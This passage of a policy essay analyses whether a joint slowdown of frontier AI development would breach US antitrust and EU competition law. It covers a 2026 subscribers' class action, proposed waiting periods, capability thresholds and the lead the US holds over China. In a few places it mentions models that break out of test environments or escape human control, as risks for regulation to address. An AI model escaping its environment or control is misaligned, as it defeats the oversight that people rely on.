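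Much depends on whether a court would condemn a slowdown per se or judge it under the rule of reason. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that it ordinarily treats such limits this way. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sports teams have to agree on some things to hold games at all, though it still struck down the limits on televised football. AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on anything, so that exception fits them poorly.

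### Arguing that competition is dangerous

The closest precedent on safety is bad for the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

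An executive who says that competition forces companies to take reckless risks is making a similar argument. It may be good game theory, but under this precedent it should be made to Congress.

Courts are wary of pacts on the pace of innovation because they can look like public service while saving their members money. In 1969, for example, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

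The companies do have some arguments that such an agreement would be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the doctrine of *ancillary restraints*, under which courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

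*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body, like those for doctors and lawyers, adopt a code forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. It argues that the code might get rule-of-reason review if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect prices or output, but it does not predict that the code would survive that review. A code strict enough to slow the whole industry would presumably affect output.

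Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a company that relied on this leniency would risk years of litigation.

### From sharing warnings to limiting speed

| Agreement | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Telling rivals about a new kind of attack | Low |
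| Joint testing | Running safety tests on each other's models | Low for models on sale, higher for unreleased ones |
| Common safety standards | Requiring the same tests before release | Depends on who sets them and whom they exclude |
| Limits on pace | Capping computing power or delaying releases together | High |

Sharing warnings has the clearest official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that reports of AI incidents and model vulnerabilities could be treated similarly, as long as companies don't also exchange prices, costs or strategic plans. Six large firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already share information through the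 Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Felstead argued in an earlier article for Lawfare that joint testing brings more legal uncertainty when it involves access to unreleased models and private safety research. A tester could learn what a rival plans to sell and when. A company would need the same information to check a rival's promise to slow down.

Common standards can protect the public, but they can also protect the companies that write them from competition. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes. A standard can also discourage companies from exceeding it. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, thinks an agreement *not* to deploy safety measures could expose the companies to charges of colluding on quality. Standards are safer for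 everyone if they set a minimum and leave each company free to do more.

Agreements to limit pace carry the most legal risk because they directly restrict what companies make. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead compares the versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan, in which a failed test triggers a stop. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, he sees little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible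 to rivals are also evidence that the companies agreed to restrict competition.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, because companies in the prisoner's dilemma need a binding deal. American courts generally won't enforce a contract whose terms break antitrust law. In the four-company prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company keeps its promise only if the penalty for cheating is more than 2 points, and no court would enforce that penalty if the deal were illegal. In the stag hunt, the companies need no penalty, so each could adopt its own policy, watch the others and match what they do, which is legal if they have not agreed to do so. One company would still have to go first without the protection of a contract.

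A public offer to slow down carries some legal risk, because the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition even when nobody accepted them.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow down, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

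The plaintiffs want to represent individual Americans who have bought paid subscriptions since 12 September, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). They ask for damages and for an order barring the companies from jointly limiting the pace of development, computing power or release dates. The order would still let each company take safety measures on its own.

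The subscribers' evidence is almost entirely public. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' approving replies as acceptance. Musk replied "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers' lawyers argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

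Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the complaint traces the alleged coordination to July's joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The statement's claim that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone is now part of a case alleging that they conspired to stop racing. Executives also use this claim to explain why they race.

The subscribers accept that safety may require slower development, but call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,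 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

This answer works well for dangers that mostly threaten a company's own customers, who can sue or leave, but less well for a catastrophe that harms everyone, where restraint is a collective action problem. The subscribers can still win without solving that problem because, under the reasoning in the engineers' case, that is Congress's job.

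The subscribers do need to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest one, because rivals can lawfully behave alike without agreeing to. The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement. Agreeing with an essay is not a promise to develop more slowly, and Altman's only firm commitment was to admit evaluators. Lehane's weeks of private talks are more promising for the subscribers, though Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation and not a broader slowdown.

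Harm would also be hard to prove, because the defendants could simply point to the models they have released since. As an invented example, suppose a jury nevertheless found that a slowdown had cut the value of 10 million subscriptions, at $20 a month, by 5 per cent for a year. The loss would be $120 million, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. A company that has just raised $81 billion could pay that. Court orders, years of litigation and further suits from business customers or state attorneys general might worry it more.

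*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) reports that the judge refused to let it separate itself. This latest reported ruling is procedural and does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

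Four days earlier, non-profit groups had sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Google and its rivals are now being sued both for allegedly slowing down together and for continuing development.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least permit them, and wrote that it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He never claimed that companies could already agree on pace. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public more confidence. Lehane likewise said that the safety talks needed no waiver.

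Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, agree that safety work needs no exemption. Kanter's reason is that "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers joint testing and sharing information about threats lawful. But the firm thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defence for an agreement on the pace of development, because a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what the law forbids.

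These positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman, Kanter and Bedoya are talking about safety work, which is mostly legal already. Amodei also wants limits on pace, which probably need government help. A company that says it needs no exemption may therefore mean that it has no plans to agree on pace.

The request also seems to have grown. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

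### The charge that a slowdown pact is a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He fears that regulation would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden young companies more than rich ones like Anthropic. Aidan Gomez made a similar complaint, though he too has a commercial interest, because his company, Cohere, competes with the largest developers.

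Companies can gain from agreeing to slow down even if AI is harmless, and from outside, such a pact looks the same as one that prevents a disaster. Suppose racing costs each of two companies 3 points in extra computing, and neither gains customers if both race. A pact to hold back saves each company 3 points but leaves customers with worse models.

Fudenberg and Koh's model helps distinguish slowdowns meant to avoid danger from those meant to raise profits. In the model, two companies that slow down together give up profit, so they would do it only to avoid danger. If a rival's progress hurt a company more than the company's own progress helped it, both companies would profit from slowing down even if there were no danger. Fiercer competition also makes restraint easier in the model, so regulators have the most reason for suspicion when companies find it easiest to agree.

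A pact that binds only its members gives outsiders a chance to catch up, which limits what the members can gain by colluding. Regulation that keeps outsiders out would remove this limit, so Ferguson has a point about combining a pact with such regulation. His objection is weaker against a temporary pact with public terms and no barriers to new companies, though a reckless outsider could defeat such a pact more easily.

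### Guidance, letters and new laws

The easiest remedy is for the agencies to say what they would allow. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Felstead proposed replacing them with guidance that covers AI safety and sets out when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The agencies opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 and took comments until May. As of July, AI Central had found no replacement. In September Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, said that the department was considering guidance on AI safety and that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".

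Two research groups asked the agencies for *safe harbours*, conditions under which a company can expect the agencies not to object. The Mercatus Center wants safe harbours for safety testing and common standards. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests protecting general collaborations whose members together hold up to 20 per cent of the market, and research collaborations up to 25 per cent. Those limits would do more for small developers than for a pact among the leaders, whose combined share would very probably be larger.

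A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This procedure suits a joint testing scheme with definite terms. But neither a letter nor guidance binds a court, a state attorney general or a subscriber who wants to sue.

Only Congress can fully exempt such an agreement from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason review for joint research ventures and can spare those that register from triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. The act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' own separate research, as an agreement to slow down would.

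Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. It would protect the kind of cooperation that already carries the least legal risk, but not agreements to slow development. The White House accord that leading developers signed that month also gave them no antitrust immunity, as Legal 500 notes.

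Felstead prefers a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and he opposes giving AI companies a general exemption from competition law.

### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition, and makes them void. Unlike the Sherman Act, it states an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in place.

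In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let the makers of most of Europe's washing machines agree to stop producing the least efficient models. The Commission counted both buyers' savings on electricity and the environmental benefit to everyone else. An agreement not to release AI models that fail a safety test would be similar in some ways.

The Commission was much harsher on carmakers that had worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts their fine at about a billion dollars. AI companies that shared a safety standard could also be fined if they treated it as a ceiling.

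Grant Murray, a British academic, has compared AI safety agreements to sustainability agreements, according to El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026). The column warns that companies made distant climate promises that nobody could check, and might do the same with safety.

The lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks EU law could allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards, if they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, he says an agreement on the pace of development could breach Article 101 if it restricted innovation or put new entrants at a disadvantage. A US antitrust waiver would not protect the companies from the European Commission, so developers that sell in both markets would need an agreement that satisfies both sets of rules.

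## What could governments require of every developer at once?

A government could limit how fast every frontier developer builds, so that a company could slow down knowing that its rivals were legally bound by the same limit. No law in force does this. Amodei asked Congress for such a law on 30 November 2026, the day he announced Anthropic's six-week delay. Within hours, Altman and Brockman proposed limits that the companies would agree on among themselves.

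### What a binding rule changes

In the two-company prisoner's dilemma from earlier, T, R, P and S are −1, −2, −10 and −11, so racing gains a company 1 point whatever its rival does. Suppose a regulator takes 3 points from any company that races. Racing alone then gives −4, worse than the −2 from holding back together, so greed is no longer a reason to race. Racing against a racing rival gives −13, worse than the −11 from holding back alone, so fear is no longer a reason either. Holding back alone is still a bad result, but a company has little reason to expect it, because its rival faces the same penalty.

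A contract with penalties would have the same effect on companies that chose to sign it, but a law also binds those that would rather race. In the deadlock described earlier, each company gains 11 points by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer a race to mutual restraint, so neither would sign. A law with a penalty of more than 11 points would stop them, but it would leave both worse off by their own reckoning, so only the danger to everyone else could justify it.

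Blocking a model can work better than a fine. A fine has to exceed what the company gains by racing, and nobody knows that figure in advance. Blocking the model reduces that gain, because a developer benefits much less from building a model early if it isn't allowed to use it.

The rule also has to cover the rivals that matter. If a law in the four-company prisoner's dilemma binds three companies and misses the fourth, the three still do far better than if everyone raced. The fourth company takes 2 points from each of them, and it would have to take more than 12 before they preferred no law. A rule with gaps is therefore acceptable to someone who thinks leads are short-lived, but not to someone who thinks first place is decisive.

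### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. But a developer could still train a dangerous model as fast as it liked and use it internally, so the plan would limit what companies sell more than how fast they develop models.

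The November essay closes much of that gap. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and not only before they release it. They disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit the models. The government can block training and internal use as well as release.
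3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. A developer that has trained a significantly more capable model waits, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks any model that passes one without the required safeguards, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

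Risk assessments and embedded evaluators would help with hidden capabilities, since a regulator could learn that a company was racing in secret, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Compulsory evaluators would also look inside Anthropic's rivals, which Anthropic's voluntary ones can't do.

Mowshowitz supports both ideas but doubts they would have much effect. He can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that would prevent a company such as Meta or xAI from complying with empty wording. He adds that Anthropic has already written one document to comply with California's law while keeping a separate safety policy of its own.

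The fifth principle comes closest to letting a company slow down safely. The leader would reach each threshold first and have to stop there until it had the safeguards. Its rivals could catch up in the meantime, but they could pass it only by putting the safeguards in place first. The leader might lose some of its lead, but it would not be overtaken by a rival that was merely less careful.

Much would depend on the agency in charge, and Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, says a bill called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Anthropic raised about 800 times that amount when it listed its shares.

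Amodei would rather have the agency block models than cap computing power. According to NDTV Profit, he had written in September that such caps, and limits on using AI to improve AI, may be easier to evade than tests of how a model behaves. By that reasoning, the waiting period in his fourth principle is one of the weaker measures.

### What a 90-day wait would do

A waiting period slows a company by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using older models. Suppose a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. Research that takes 90 days with the old model would take 60 with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. If the new model tripled their speed, the same research would take 30 days and the delay would be 60 days.

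The wait therefore slows companies more as AI gets better at building AI. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. If each generation of models needs the help of the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, short enough to fit 26 waits into a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may lengthen over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improvement would run for six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with almost 18 months for six 90-day waits. Häggström had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while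 driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and he wants the car to stop.

The short wait makes more sense for a company acting alone. Suppose one company finishes a model 60 days before its rival finishes an equally good one. If only the first company waits 90 days, the rival starts using its model for research 30 days before the first company does. If both have to wait, the first company keeps its 60-day head start. A legal waiting period would protect a company that held back, and it could be much longer than any company would choose on its own.

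The wording of a law could undo this protection. Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If a law applied the same test to the whole industry, a rival that only matched the leader's model would not be advancing the frontier, so it could skip the wait and overtake the leader. Comparing each new model with the same developer's previous one would close this loophole.

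Inspectors would also have to see which models a company's researchers were using. Amodei would exempt work on alignment and security, but a company in a hurry could describe much of its ordinary research as alignment or security work.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They say its September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

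They propose two principles. The first is a limit on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and this limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They want it to apply even to an AI that shares human values perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The second is that a developer should pass each capability threshold only after showing it has sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

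If every developer had to obey them, thresholds like these would work much like Amodei's fifth principle. But the memo does not give governments a specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the memo leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Without penalties, such a standard might hold in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

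OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so a better model has a lower score. But scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text differently. If one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1 in 100, its perplexity on that word is 100. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 10, it predicts the word equally well, but its perplexity is 10.

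Developers could correct for this by agreeing on a common text and scoring method, but the measure would still miss some progress. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, which his own plan would also need.

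### A standards body for AI

According to Sacks, who opposes the idea, Hassabis and Amodei both support a standards body for AI. Sacks calls it a "FINRA for AI", after the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In August 2026 he described a body that would report to the government and test and approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his nickname for the result, a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

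If approval were compulsory, a company could test its models thoroughly without worrying that a rival would skip the tests. This would address competition over safety spending but do much less about competition over speed, since a developer could keep building while its last model waited for approval. A long wait could even make restraint harder, because finished models would stay hidden from rivals for longer. The approving body could avoid this by announcing which models it had received and how capable they were.

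### The White House accord

The accord that the leading American developers signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 3 December officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to set dates for carrying it out. CNA (2026) reports what they agreed:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
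| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for making sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these steps concerns speed. A company could keep every promise while building models twice as fast as before. The accord's advantage is that it includes all the American developers that their rivals are most likely to fear. The government could later ask these companies to add limits on pace. Refusing would break no law, but a company might hesitate to anger officials who had already made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6.

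### What existing laws require

The European Union has the strictest law in force. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. That power applies to every company that sells there, but a company can still train models as fast as it likes and use them elsewhere.

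Amodei describes the laws in California, Illinois and New York as transparency laws. They require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both laws bind only the developers of models. An earlier Californian bill, which failed, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Those companies are well placed to notice a secret training run.

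These laws require the same minimum of safety work from every covered company, so a careful developer has a little less to fear from a rival that would otherwise have done none. None of them limits how fast companies develop AI, and the penalties are small by the industry's standards. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Some bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, this requirement would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if it does no harm. But the government would learn about much more than it could act on. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts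 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An enforceable ban would do more than any waiting period to relieve the fear of being overtaken by another American company. Amodei rejects stopping altogether because he thinks AI's benefits are great and that authoritarian states might build it first.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its strongest companies get the regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it, and he has repeated the charge since.

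His most specific complaint concerns a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress. The bill classes a model as a frontier system if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, while today's leading models take about 10²⁷. He argues that the low threshold would burden small developers and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also thinks a start-up that adapts someone else's model of that size would presumably have to obey all the rules, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, warns more broadly in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) that without start-ups a few rich incumbents would control the market.

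Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Anthropic's June framework did so by covering only developers that passed the 10²⁵ threshold and also either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Few start-ups would meet both tests. If the draft bill leaves out the revenue or spending test, Sacks's criticism of the bill is a good one, and restoring the test would answer it. Sacks allows that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, according to UA.News.

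A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would cover today's serious rivals just as well, but not forever, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a company could match one of today's 10²⁷ models with 10²⁶ calculations in about two years. A company that had slowed down would then face a rival that the rules didn't cover. Anthropic's framework deals with this by having the criteria reviewed every year and eventually replaced with tests of capability.

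Critics also question who would do the checking. Hot Air objects that many of the likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Amodei's plan allows government staff to do the work instead, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. An objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is harder to answer. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

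The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture. UA.News reports his view that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are mostly wary of the industry. His argument is more reassuring about the passage of a law than about the years afterwards, when an agency would be adjusting technical thresholds that few voters follow.

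Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from the proposal. A waiting period most disadvantages the company whose new model would speed up its research the most. When Anthropic is ahead, asking for one looks like a sacrifice. OhmyNews finds the timing suspicious because the essay appeared soon after Google released Gemini 4, which by some assessments outperforms Claude. But nobody knows which company will be ahead when a law takes effect, so no company can be sure the wait would favour it.

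### Slow legislatures and an unwilling president

Amodei admits that Congress can take several years to act, and in June he expected even early measures to be at least a year behind the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that month that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A law that arrives late may make things worse for a time, because developers who see it coming have a reason to finish their largest models first.

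One remedy is to pass a short law and leave the details to an agency. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could lengthen the 60- to 90-day wait and set new thresholds without asking Congress again. This would make the rules quicker to change, but it would also give more power to the officials whom Le Pogam distrusts.

Trump is a more immediate obstacle. Alberto reports that he rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

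*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down alone without permission, as Anthropic has shown, but it needs a government to require its rivals to do the same.

States could act without the president. A large state could ban sales of any model whose developer had ignored a waiting period, and few developers would give up California's customers. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further. OpenAI's own framework, published in June, would have federal law override state law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that the framework specified this override far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the rest of it depends on. If Congress overrode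 the states without setting its own limit, a company that wanted its American rivals bound by law would have no other legislature to turn to.

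## Does rivalry between the United States and China defeat restraint?

Rivalry with China limits how long American companies can slow down together without losing their lead, but it doesn't rule out a short slowdown. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The companies could slow down for longer than that only if there were an agreement with China or they were willing to come second.

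The fear that China would take over is a reason for the whole American industry not to slow down, but a much weaker reason for any one company. A chief executive who slows down alone has mainly American rivals to fear. While Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks, OpenAI and Google kept building models, so the delay alone could not give China the lead.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. By that index, American developers built every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

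More recent estimates mostly concern *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies lead in these models, so the estimates are a fair guide to China's progress, though some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored slightly below a Google model from five months earlier.

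The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested general capabilities in April and placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Other measures suggest that the gap has almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts it at 2.7 per cent. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on a ranking based on users' votes. But when British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking skills, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary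 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found them well below those of the newest American models. Users' votes reflect which answers people like, so they are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities.

The gap could also change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It predicts that the gap probably won't narrow much within two or three years, because of American export controls and China's difficulty in making advanced chips, but its longer-term forecast is less certain.

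### What a four-month lead allows

Suppose every American developer slows down while China's best models are four months behind. If 100 per cent is the frontier's normal pace, the time until China catches up is four months divided by the difference between the two countries' speeds.

| American speed | China at 100% | China at 75% | China at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full pause) | 4 months | 5.3 months | 2.7 months |
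| 50% | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 75% | 16 months | China never catches up | 5.3 months |

American companies can therefore slow down for much longer than they can stop before losing their lead. In the earlier example, Amodei's proposed 90-day wait before using a new model for research delayed each generation of models by 30 days. If China had no such rule and kept the pace American companies would have had without it, the wait would use up a four-month lead after four generations, or about a year.

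The table assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on what American companies do, but Chinese developers gain some of their speed by copying. They can reproduce methods that American companies invented, or train their own models on the outputs of American ones, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing. Epoch AI thinks that training on a rival's outputs could let a developer use several times less computing, but that copying is better for catching up than for overtaking. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy. The middle column shows what happens if this slows them by a quarter.

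China might instead speed up because it saw a chance to win, as in the last column. American companies would also lose something by pausing if they had begun using their best models to improve the next ones. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and a developer on either side may have a better one that it has not released.

A government that wants to keep some of its lead can't use all of it. If it insists on staying two months ahead, every figure in the table halves.

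### Models that anyone can download

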